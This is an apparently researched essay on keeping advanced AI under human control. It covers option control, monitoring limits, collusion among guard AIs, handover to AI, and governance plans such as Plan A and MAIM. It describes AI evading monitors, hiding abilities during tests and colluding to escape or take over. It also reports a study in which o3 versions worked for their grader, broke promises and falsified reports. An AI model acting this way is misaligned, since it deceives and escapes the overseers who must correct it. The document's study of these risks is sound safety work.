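A company that builds an AI system more capable than its own staff starts in a better position than the small state. The ministers had to plan against an army and spies that already existed, while the company decides what its system can reach, which tasks it receives and how long it runs. The company can also copy the system exactly and test it before relying on it. In habryka's account, a stronger side defeats a weaker one by building a model of it and trying out situations until one produces the desired response. A developer can do much the same to its own AI, using fresh copies that remember nothing of earlier trials, which no government could do with a foreign general staff.

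A company may have to rely on delegates of the same kind as the AI system it wants to check. People can't read everything a capable AI produces, and may not understand what they do read, so they use other AI systems to help. These delegates may share training data with the system they check, or even be copies of it. Control research generally pairs weaker models that developers trust with stronger ones they don't.

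### Limiting what an AI can do

In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways for developers to stop an AI from turning against them: shaping what it wants and controlling its options. In his framework, an AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 20. It will attempt a takeover if it thinks the chance of success is above 20%. If that chance is now 25%, developers could prevent the attempt by cutting it to 15% or by making cooperation worth 30 to the AI, even though a takeover would still be possible.

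The main difficulty with restricting rogue options is what Carlsmith calls superhuman strategies, which people might be unable to think of in advance or to recognise while the AI is carrying them out. Listing every danger in advance is hard even against an equal. In Carlsmith's example, one robber tries to steal a painting from a museum and an equally skilled robber defends it. The defender may see so many ways to take the painting that he can't block them all. Recognising a theft in progress is easier, so a guard can sometimes stop a theft that a list of precautions wouldn't have prevented.

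The first of four obstacles to guarding an AI is that checking every action may cost too much. If an AI can escape in five actions and overseers check one action in 1,000 at random, there is a 99.5% chance that they check none of the five. To have a 99% chance of checking at least one, they would have to check about 60% of all the AI's actions.

Checks can also come too late. A monitor might flag an action at night that no reviewer sees until morning. OpenAI's failed automatic stop in September shows that a quick alert isn't enough. Carlsmith thinks developers can largely solve scarcity and delay by spending more on computing power, if they have AI checkers they can trust.

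The other two obstacles are opacity and adversarial pressure. Developers understand little of how their models reason, so they mostly have to judge the models by their behavior. A model may also work against the checks, for example by hiding its abilities during a test. AI systems that help with the checks may approve bad work or fail to report weaknesses. This pressure makes the other obstacles worse, because a model that understands the checks can choose when to act against them.

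Developers can limit an AI's abilities as well as its surroundings, for instance by leaving dangerous subjects out of its training. The AI may work out the missing knowledge anyway, and a superintelligence by definition far exceeds people at every cognitive task, so it can't be weak at the dangerous ones. Developers can test the surroundings by having a team attack them. If they fear a five-step escape, the team can try each step separately, so that no success leads to a real escape. A failed attack is only limited evidence of safety, because another attacker of similar ability may think of something the first missed.

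Overseers would probably need superhuman help to guard against superhuman strategies. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about getting it from trusted systems, which developers can safely assume aren't scheming, such as very weak models. Many of these systems working together might detect what none could detect alone. He calls it "extremely dicey" to rely on untrusted systems to guard a superintelligence, because they might collude with it in ways that people couldn't recognise.

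Carlsmith also wants developers to reward cooperation. They could offer an AI something it values for reporting misbehaviour by itself or other AIs, and give the reward only for reports they can verify. For this to work, the AI has to believe the offer. A very capable AI should be good at telling which offers are real, but researchers have already made false offers to models in experiments, which could make honest offers less credible. Carlsmith opposes threats, partly because AIs may deserve moral concern and partly because threats between powerful agents could end very badly.

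Rewards work best on weaker systems, since an AI that can easily take over could take the reward too. Overseers also need something safe to do once they detect a problem. If an AI is helping to fight a war when its overseers catch it misbehaving, switching it off could let the enemy invade. Carlsmith therefore sees limiting an AI's options mainly as a way to use early, weaker systems safely. Developers would use those systems' work to learn how to shape AI motives reliably, well before they built a superintelligence.

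### When the guards are also a danger

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem* states a common reason for pessimism, the hypothesis that only a superintelligent agent can stop another from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An agent with that advantage could overpower the rest of the world.

AI systems built to guard against another AI can become a danger themselves. Suppose a company builds one superintelligent agent and nine others to watch it. If no single agent could take over but all ten together could, people would be safe only while the agents chose not to. People could also lose control if the agents fought each other for power instead of cooperating. A small state would face a similar problem if it invited nine foreign armies to protect it from its neighbour.

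Carlsmith finds the hypothesis plausible but not clearly true. It would be false if defence were much easier than attack where it mattered, or if the guarding could be done by narrower systems, such as a program that finds flaws in software but has no long-term plans of its own. Even if people need superintelligent guards, the danger of a joint takeover depends on whether the guards can work together.

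### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI safety researchers are wrong to assume that advanced systems would unite against people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that developers can arrange systems so that collusion is a losing strategy even for selfish ones. He lists conditions that help or hinder it:

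| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A plan that works if only some join | A plan that fails unless all join |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Free communication | A few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe |
| Shared knowledge of the situation | Little shared knowledge |

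He argues that developers have practical reasons to choose the conditions in the second column, because competing systems produce better proposals and a varied group of critics finds more mistakes. In his design, some AIs compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems with them, and people use the critics' advice to choose between the plans. Specialised systems then carry out the steps, while others monitor the work and report to people. Each system does a limited job, as an employee does in a large organisation.

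Suppose 20 AI critics examine a plan, and each has a 90% chance of helping to hide a dangerous flaw. If they decide independently and one honest report is enough to expose the flaw, it stays hidden 12% of the time, or 0.5% of the time with 50 critics. If people instead trust the majority of the 20, the flaw almost always stays hidden. A group of untrustworthy systems can therefore be fairly trustworthy, but only if people take a lone objection seriously.

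Listening to every objection means hearing many false ones. If each of the 20 critics independently objects to 5% of sound plans, about 64% of sound plans will receive at least one false objection. People then have to decide which objections are right, and they may be unable to.

The calculation also assumes that the critics decide independently. Adding critics can't reduce the risk from a weakness they all share, and current models make many of the same mistakes. Drexler calls for critics with different histories and goals, which addresses this problem, but developers would have to check that the systems differed in more than their names and instructions.

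A further objection is that systems much cleverer than their designers may find a way to cooperate that the designers missed. They might not even need to communicate, since the programs that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma by simulating each other. Those programs have access to each other's code, though, and Drexler's design would restrict that kind of knowledge. His argument shows that collusion isn't inevitable, but not that a particular company will prevent it or could tell if it had failed.

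The AI safety researcher known as davidad hopes that AIs will cooperate with each other. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, which covers his views in 2026, describes a future with rogue AIs and many aligned ones. He expects the aligned AIs to form a defensive coalition and use formal proofs to establish facts to each other. He thinks they would find this easier than the rogue AIs would, because good AIs are good in the same way while each rogue AI has its own aims. Gabriel Alfour strongly disagreed with him in a dialogue about whether goodness is a natural concept that different minds would share. The proposal also depends on the aligned AIs being similar, which Drexler wants to avoid, so a flaw in one member of the coalition might be a flaw in all of them.

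### When more AI systems make catastrophe more likely

The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* uses a simple model to explore how many AI systems are needed to keep each other in check. Each of n systems has a capability drawn independently from the same distribution. A system with capability x goes rogue with probability p(x), and the others can shut it down if their combined capacity, C, exceeds x. A catastrophe occurs if a rogue system escapes.

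If the other systems can't combine their efforts, C is the capability of the most capable of them. Only the most capable system overall can then escape, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that this system goes rogue. Adding systems doesn't change that chance if all are equally likely to go rogue, but raises it if more capable systems are more likely to.

For example, suppose one system in ten is exceptional, and that exceptional systems go rogue 20% of the time and ordinary ones 2%. With a single system, the chance of catastrophe is 3.8%. With ten, there is a 65% chance that the most capable one is exceptional, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 13.7%.

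Redundancy works very well if the others cooperate perfectly, so that C is the sum of their capabilities. If capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and every system goes rogue with the same probability p, the chance of catastrophe is

p / (n − 1)!

where (n − 1)! means 1 × 2 × … × (n − 1). With p at 0.05, this is 2.5% for three systems, 0.2% for five and about one in seven million for ten.

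The full model covers the cases in between. If the M most capable of the other systems work together and have a total capability of S, their capacity is

C = aS / Mᶜ,

and the systems choose the M that gives the highest capacity. The exponent c is the cost of working together. At 0 the systems cooperate perfectly, and at 1 or more cooperation doesn't help. The number a is below 1 if escaping is easier than catching, and above 1 if it is harder.

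Suppose all the guards are equally capable and a rogue system is three times as capable as each of them. If a is 1, it takes nine guards to match the rogue when c is 0.5, but 243 when c is 0.8. If a is 0.5 and c is 0.5, it takes 36 guards.

When escape is easy, extra systems can be harmful even if the more capable ones are no more likely to go rogue. If ten equally capable systems each have an independent 5% chance of going rogue, a is 0.5, and cooperation doesn't help, then any rogue system escapes. The chance that at least one escapes is 40%, compared with 5% for a single system. But if c is 0.5, the other nine have 1.5 times the capacity they need, and no rogue escapes. Whether the tenth system helps prevent escapes or only adds risk depends on how well the systems can work together.

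Nobody knows the real values, so the post gives results for a range of guesses. These average a 5% chance that a system goes rogue, and the post assumes that escaping is usually easier than catching. While the systems are still fairly similar, it finds with 95% confidence that the risk is at most 15% with ten systems and about 1% with 200. After a long period in which improvements build on each other, a risk above 10% remains quite likely even with 200. By then, a system one standard deviation above the typical one is about 24 times as capable, compared with 2.7 times at first, so a single leader can more easily overpower the rest.

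The post therefore recommends redundancy mainly for the early stages of superhuman AI, as Carlsmith does for limits on options. It acknowledges that the model leaves out collusion and links between the systems' capabilities. These omissions are serious because the post begins with many instances of the same AI, which would probably share the same flaws. A 2% chance that they all go rogue together would exceed the risk calculated in the model for 200 systems.

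### Handing over to AI

If people can't check what AI systems do and can't rely on other systems to restrain them, they may have to decide whether to trust the AI systems. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), a post from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, examines this decision. It describes a range of approaches. At one end, developers treat every AI as though it were scheming as skilfully as it could. At the other, which the post calls full deference, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside dangers and choosing strategy, and developers could no longer stop them if they turned out to be badly misaligned.

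Developers can hand over work to AI gradually. They might trust it with research that people can't check while keeping strategic decisions for themselves, or trust it with some tasks and restrict it on others. After a partial handover, people can still notice some failures and take the work back.

Redwood Research expects that refusing to hand over to AI will become uncompetitive and that control will stop working once AI is capable enough. It thinks handing over is probably the best remaining option if developers are in a great hurry, but it would much prefer more time for safety work. It recommends handing over to systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires and whose thinking is no better than that of top human experts, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to check. These systems might still work more than 30 times as fast as people, so they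 could do two and a half years of one expert's work in a month.

Before a handover, developers would need to establish that the AI isn't scheming or otherwise trying to gain power, and that it will do good work on vague, difficult problems when nobody can check the answer. The second condition requires sound judgement as well as good intentions, because the AI would have to foresee safety problems and decide when to slow down. An AI that is excellent at programming could still fail to meet it.

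The AI doesn't have to be perfect at first. Redwood Research hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation of AI is good enough to make the next one more aligned, wiser and more competent. To illustrate, suppose an AI with flaws of size e produces a successor with flaws of size e². After five generations, flaws of 0.9 would shrink to 0.03 while flaws of 1.1 would grow to 21, so two systems that looked almost the same at the handover would lead to very different futures.

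Real AI development won't follow such a neat rule, and Redwood Research is unsure how easy the basin is to reach or exactly how it works. If an AI starts outside it, the result could be a catastrophe, with no human control left to correct the mistake. A less serious weakness, such as poor research judgement, could also be dangerous, because the AI might be slow to improve the safety of its successors while rivals kept building more powerful systems. It might not know how much effort safety needed, because progress on safety would be hard for both people and AIs to measure.

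Redwood Research calls the extra work of keeping a new AI system trustworthy a tax. Suppose the next advance takes a month of work on capabilities and two months of this extra work. A rival that skips the safety work can make the same advance in one month, so the careful project needs a two-month lead or some way to slow the rival down. Redwood Research tentatively estimates that if AI systems get a good start, they have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as a month.

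Developers also have to decide how long to test an AI before handing over to it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that their trust in the AI is misplaced, and three more months of testing would cut this to 10%. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of an outside disaster in those months is below about 11%. This favours waiting unless the outside danger is severe, provided the tests reduce the chance of misplaced trust. Redwood Research mostly sets aside the question of whether they do, by assuming that developers have dealt separately with scheming and with models that behave differently when they know they are being tested.

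### Delegates that work for the grader

Experiments on one of OpenAI's older models suggest that this is a strong assumption. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader often determines which behaviour is rewarded. A model whose goal is to please the grader and one whose goal is to do what its developers intended behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Tests of this kind can't distinguish them, just as staff in London couldn't distinguish a free radio operator from a captured one who sent the expected messages.

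In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is working for its grader rather than for users or OpenAI's leaders. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. The documents taught one copy that the grader preferred one style of code and that users or OpenAI's leaders preferred another, and taught the second copy the reverse. If each copy writes in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model is working for the grader.

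The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it always identified whom each model had been trained to please. It was less reliable on three other sets of tasks, where the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

The researchers then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. This trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two. When the conflict was instead between users, leaders and European law, the results changed comparatively little from version to version.

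Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

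Changing the belief that the grader rewards honesty to the opposite belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by almost 70. The late version looks more honest than the early one under the first belief but far less honest under the second, so a developer who tested only under the first would trust the wrong model.

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, produced a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also studied a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

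These results don't show that the models now on sale behave this way. The o3 versions had no safety training, o3 is old, and the researchers had implanted the beliefs. The findings apply mainly to programming tasks, and some models recognise such conflicts as tests and answer accordingly. But safety training may not remove the problem. If developers punish a model for breaking promises, it may learn to keep them or learn only that this grader checks for broken ones.

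Whether a model has learned to do good work or to please graders is crucial in a handover, because developers want to hand over exactly the work they can't grade. Like an envoy who follows his instructions only while the ministers are watching, a model that has learned to please graders has no clear reason to do that work well.

### The dispute over ceding decisions

In November 2026, the heads of AI companies began arguing publicly about handing decisions to AI. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) described this as a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will eventually give superintelligent AI the power to make decisions, and in many cases should.

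Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took the other side, warning against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society shouldn't give up its legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei, according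 to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei hadn't addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

These companies compete, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before, so each side had reasons to present itself as the defender of human control. Amodei, Wang and Altman seem to agree on the central point, since all three say AI shouldn't govern people.

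In practice, it is harder to tell where they disagree. Amodei distinguishes government by AI from AI that carries out particular tasks. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), which carries Axios's account, he says more freedom for AI is often desirable in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. The first two have a clear purpose, and people can check the result by counting crashes or running a clinical trial.

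Writing software is a harder case when the software is the next AI system. Anthropic said Claude already wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up work on its successor. If staff approve code they can't fully check, they keep the formal authority, but much of the real authority passes to the AI. A company could hand over much of its authority this way without deciding to. Amodei said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own.

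## Plans for advanced AI that allow for their own failure

A company can check its own AI systems carefully and still face disaster because a competitor releases a dangerous one. Several researchers have therefore written plans that cover AI development as a whole and include steps to take if part of the plan fails. They disagree about which failures to prepare for and whether the preparation is worthwhile.

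### The eight conditions in Google's plan

Google DeepMind published its plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI in April 2025. The plan, by Ijitoye, Everitt and colleagues (2025), concentrates on technical ways to prevent misuse and misalignment. Michael Dickens, in *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, calls it the best plan he knows of from a leading AI company, but finds that it works only if at least eight things are true:

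1. AI improves at a fairly predictable pace, without unexpectedly large jumps.
2. Once a dangerous ability appears, there is enough time to work out safeguards.
3. Google, or someone else, can tell what level of ability is dangerous.
4. Tests reveal dangerous abilities where they exist.
5. Google can align the AI it uses for alignment research, or can easily spot misalignment in it, or doesn't need it to be aligned.
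6. Google will spend enough computing power on alignment research instead of something more profitable.
7. An AI useful enough to solve alignment doesn't itself threaten humanity's survival.
8. Alignment is a problem that an AI short of superintelligence can solve.

Dickens calls this a depth-first plan. Like the ministers' escape by sea, it can fail even if each condition is likely to hold. He wrote most of the post soon after April 2025 and finished it a year later, so he isn't sure that companies' current plans have the same weakness.

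He overstates the case when he writes that the whole plan fails if any one condition does. If Google slightly misjudges which level of ability is dangerous, for example, it may still have time to correct the mistake. The plan also aims both to train models not to pursue harmful goals and to limit the damage they can do if that training fails.

Dickens wants a breadth-first plan, in which each action can work even if the conditions for the earlier ones fail. Action X relies on condition A. Action Y works even if A is false, but needs B. Action Z works even if A and B are both false, but needs C. For example, a company might rely on tests to catch a dangerous model, on isolated computers to contain it if the tests miss it, and on an agreement with other companies to shut down shared services if it escapes.

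Dickens advises people to focus on the paths that depend on the fewest conditions, but adds in a footnote that the joint probability of the conditions is what really matters. For example, a path with four conditions, each 90% likely once the earlier ones hold, succeeds 66% of the time, while a path with two conditions, each 60% likely, succeeds 36% of the time.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a company plan that includes what to do if it fails. Researchers audit a model several times while building it. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change plans and try to explain why alignment seems so hard.

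If a company keeps trying until a model passes its audits, the model that passes may still be misaligned. Suppose the audits pass every aligned model but also one misaligned model in ten. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass will be misaligned. If nine attempts in ten do, about 47% will be. A company should therefore trust a model that passes on the twentieth attempt much less than one that passes on the first, because repeated failures suggest that most attempts produce misaligned models.

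### Plans for different amounts of political will

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, starts from how much support safety work will have. His five plans, from the most political will to the least, are:

| Plan | Who supports it | Time it buys | Work it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries | 10 years | Extensive safety research while AI advances slowly |
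| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Concentrated safety research |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months | Rapid work on misalignment, then a possibly rough handover to AI |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little | Getting useful research out of AI and preparing a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Building political will |

He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Even so, he recommends working mainly on Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

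These plans differ from an ordinary set of fallbacks because a researcher can't choose the best one. A safety team with 20 people and little computing power has to work under Plan D. But much of its work would still be useful if support grew. For example, a reliable test for scheming is worth having whether the company has two months or ten years.

### An off switch that nobody has to use yet

Dickens considers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) the broadest published plan. It examines four possible futures and how each could end well.

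An unsigned online *Summary* of the paper describes three of them. In the US National Project, the United States leads development, which might prevent a rival power from locking in authoritarian rule but could speed up a global arms race. Under a Light-Touch approach, companies compete and keep neglecting safety. Under the Threat of Sabotage, countries hold each other back by threatening attacks, and the risk of miscalculation is high.

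Barnett and Scher prefer the fourth, Off Switch and Halt, in which governments would build the means to stop dangerous AI development and then use them. Barnett and Scher ask how controls on specialised chips could enforce a long moratorium, what computing governments would need to monitor afterwards, and how companies and governments should respond to an emergency. Dickens takes their paper to mean that this path depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways.

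Building an off switch doesn't commit a government to using it, so governments that disagree about the danger could still agree to build one. They would then have to agree on what should trigger its use, and if they can't, the switch may go unused when it is needed.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains the full text of a possible treaty. Because nobody expects countries to adopt the treaty soon, the paper also sets out stages that lead up to it. If negotiations stall halfway, the earlier stages might still be useful.

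A government that builds advanced AI itself can still prepare to stop. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US project continually assess whether it is on track to control systems more intelligent than people, and stay able to abandon rapid development if it isn't. That would be hard for officials who had promised to win and had spent years and large sums of money on the project.

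### A deal with China that might collapse

In July 2026, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announced Plan A, a detailed scenario in which decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A is a recommendation rather than a forecast. Scott Alexander, who helped write parts of it, explains it in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) goes through the scenario year by year. In 2029 the United States and China agree to declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. Most other countries join. Training resumes in 2030, with almost all AI research open to view so that outsiders can spot dangerous methods. In 2035 the countries pause again, because AI now matches top human experts in every field. They use these AIs, under heavy guard, to work on alignment. If alignment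 is still unsolved, the second pause can continue indefinitely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, discussed it in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Plan A also takes seriously an indefinite halt, which it calls Plan S, and grants that this might be better than its own proposal. Its main reason for not preferring a halt is that any deal will probably end eventually. Alexander points out that the START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades but expired in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a deal has a 7% chance of collapsing each year, it has a 48% chance of lasting ten years but only an 11% chance of lasting 30. The members of a deal should therefore achieve something lasting while it holds.

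A collapse could leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Computing power would have kept growing during the deal, so the countries might resume their race with 10 or even 100 times as much. Plan A aims to make this growth reversible. China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its new ones in Mongolia. If the deal fails, each side destroys its new machines rather than let the other seize them. The race would then restart from roughly where it stood before the deal.

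This fallback lets an army destroy data centres, but it can't make researchers forget a better algorithm, so the plan is designed to get progress from larger machines instead of new methods. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, Thomas Larsen, who led the project, concludes that the extra data centres are a good idea only if rapid growth has large benefits, inspectors can reliably verify what the machines are doing, and the destruction would work. Although the plan is meant to survive failure, it therefore contains a chain of conditions of the kind Dickens warns about.

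The plan also leaves out some failures. It assumes that the United States acts in the world's best interests, while China behaves as it would in real life. According to the same summary, the authors unfortunately say little about what would happen if AI advanced more slowly than they expect.

They do consider what could happen without a deal. Their other plans use nearly the same letters as Greenblatt's, and he is one of the six authors. Hamamoto gives these estimates for each:

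| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages Chinese AI and spends the longer lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows its own companies by law | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races, with at least 1% of resources on safety | 25% | 25–50% |

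The figures for the chance of avoiding a takeover are rough guesses by one author, Eli Lifland, who says he isn't confident in the exact numbers. The authors disagree widely about the risk of takeover. For Plan C, Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at about 70%, and Greenblatt at about 20%. For Plan A, individual authors' estimates imply a risk of 19 to 30%, well above the 7% in Greenblatt's earlier post.

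The table still helps explain Greenblatt's advice. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises the overall chance of avoiding a takeover by 0.47 points. If Plan D is 30% likely, improving its success rate from 25% to 27% raises the overall chance slightly more, by 0.6 points. The better use of a year's work depends on how hard each change is to make, and nobody has measured that.

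Under Plan C, a company must also decide when to pause and use up its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that it should usually wait until its AI is almost capable enough for a handover, even though it might lose control of the AI before then. If a company with a four-month lead pauses too early, it will have no time left to check the AI before handing over to it. A company with a much larger lead could pause both early and just before the handover, but the roadmap describes such a lead as unlikely.

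### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), another strategy for a world without a deal. As the CAIS Action Fund summarises it, MAIM adapts the Cold War logic of mutual assured destruction. States threaten to sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for dominance through AI before it succeeds.

MAIM doesn't require rivals to trust each other or sign anything, so it could be a fallback if talks fail. But the threat has to be very reliable, because the prize is so large. Suppose a state values dominance at 100, and a sabotaged project would cost it 20. If rivals stop the project with probability s, its expected gain is

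(1 − s) × 100 − s × 20.

This is positive unless s is above 83%, so a state that thinks it has a one in four chance of hiding its project will try.

The strategy also requires states to decide when to strike, which is hard because an ordinary training run may look much like a bid for dominance. A state could start a war over a commercial product, or wait for proof until it is too late to act. A rival could also fake evidence to provoke an attack on a third country. And MAIM does little about an AI that escapes from a project that rival states had decided to tolerate.

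In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Plan A's destruction of data centres a version of MAIM. States know more under Plan A, because inspectors are already inside the data centres and the two sides have agreed in advance which machines to destroy. Under MAIM alone, each state has to rely on its spies.

### A playbook instead of a plan

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that humanity did not need a single plan for avoiding an AI takeover. People need a plan for something like starting a company, where they will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several difficult things. Karnofsky thought humanity had a reasonable chance of avoiding a takeover even without much more effort, so he preferred a "playbook", a set of measures that each improve the odds.

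He chose alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, careful AI companies, and better information security. Each is meant to help a little if it partly succeeds and a lot if it fully does, even if people neglect the other three. For instance, security that delays the theft of a powerful model by a few months gives its developers more time for safety work. A voluntary standard that companies can partly evade might still make careless development more awkward, and governments could later turn it into law.

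Karnofsky thought helping AI companies was the measure most likely to do harm, because a company can always find reasons to keep racing. He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owned shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

The playbook's appeal depends on how much partial successes reduce the risk. If four measures each remove a fifth of the remaining risk, they cut a 50% risk to about 20%. But if an AI takeover is nearly certain unless somebody solves alignment completely, four partial successes help very little. Karnofsky acknowledged that people who expect failure by default want something more like a plan.

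In practice the two approaches are more similar than they look. Kokotajlo also expects people to muddle through if they succeed at all. He compares Plan A to preparing for war, which never goes as planned but nobody wins without planning. Alexander adds that governments make large changes during crises and tend to use whatever plausible plan is ready.

### The costs of having several plans

Preparing many plans can leave too little money for the best one. Suppose a budget would give one plan a 60% chance of success. If dividing it equally among four plans gives each only a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is just 19%, assuming they are independent. This happens when a plan needs a minimum effort to work at all. An inspection system, for example, fails if it misses half the chips. But if the first money spent on a plan helps more than later money, so that a quarter of the budget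 gives each plan a 30% chance, dividing it raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 76%.

Businesses face a similar problem. According to notes on the book *Strategy Beyond the Hockey Stick*, companies often spread their budgets evenly and so can't make the large moves that would change their position. But a company's departments compete for the same budget, while plans for AI need specialists who can't easily do each other's jobs, such as diplomats and chip engineers. The plans compete more directly for funding and political leaders' attention.

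Some additions to a plan cost so little that they may be worth funding even if their chance of success is tiny. A reader of Dickens's post proposed publishing more stories in which AI systems behave well, in the hope that future models would learn from them. The reader doubted that this would have much effect, but it wouldn't interfere with any other strategy. One person had received a grant to produce $5,000 worth of such stories.

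A visible fallback can also encourage recklessness. Suppose a company's training run has a 10% chance of going badly wrong, and a fallback prevents the harm half the time. The remaining risk is 5%. If the fallback makes the company confident enough to attempt runs with a 25% chance of going wrong, the remaining risk is 12.5%, higher than the 10% it faced without a fallback.

Critics already suspect companies of using talk of a pause in this way. Scientific American quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted in 2026 that Anthropic's call for a brake on AI development was genuine and thought its chief executive wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic didn't answer the magazine's questions about how the brake would work.

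This is a good reason to distrust a vague fallback, but a weaker reason to have none. Outsiders can ask a company to state in advance what would trigger the fallback and to show that it works. They can also judge the company's risks as if the fallback didn't exist. Plan A warns that its Plan B could be abused in a similar way, since a government could carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown that was supposed to justify it.

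Some plans are incompatible. Plan A makes almost all AI research public, but one critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted governments to restrict it to researchers with security clearances, so that ideas would spread more slowly. Someone who had worked on the scenario preferred to restrict the supply of computing power and let algorithms improve, which is nearly the reverse of Plan A. A government that tried Plan A and changed its mind couldn't make the published research secret again. Sabotaging Chinese data centres could similarly rule out a later deal with China.

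The order in which governments try plans therefore matters. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, the United States can attempt negotiations first and keep plans B, C and D as backups. It can also begin with steps that several plans need. Tracking chips and developing ways to inspect data centres would help Plan A, Plan S, and Barnett and Scher's Off Switch. But if inspections proved unreliable, all three would suffer at once in a common-cause failure.

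### Where a wait of 60 to 90 days would fit

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and in a second essay in November he proposed specific rules. He opposes a general pause, and his rules are a smaller step than Plan A. He wants US law to require risk assessments and outside testing, and to let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

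This is closest to the AI Futures Project's Plan C+, in which the United States slows its own companies by law without attacking China's. One wait is as long as the shortest period in Greenblatt's Plan C, but the law would impose it on every company, not just the leader. In August, the AI Futures Project suggested a stricter version that would let companies automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

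In July, before Amodei's proposal, Kokotajlo argued that three months was nowhere near enough to solve alignment. But Amodei's wait would apply to each much stronger model. If there were five such models on the way to superintelligence, the waits would total 10 to 15 months, which reaches the lower end of Greenblatt's Plan B. The actual delay would be shorter, because staff and older models could keep working on the next system during each wait. The extra time would improve safety only if companies used it for safety work.

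Dean Ball signed the July letter asking for help to pace AI development. *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as saying that he and most of the signers he knows have in mind only a temporary slowdown, with AI still advancing much faster than it does today.

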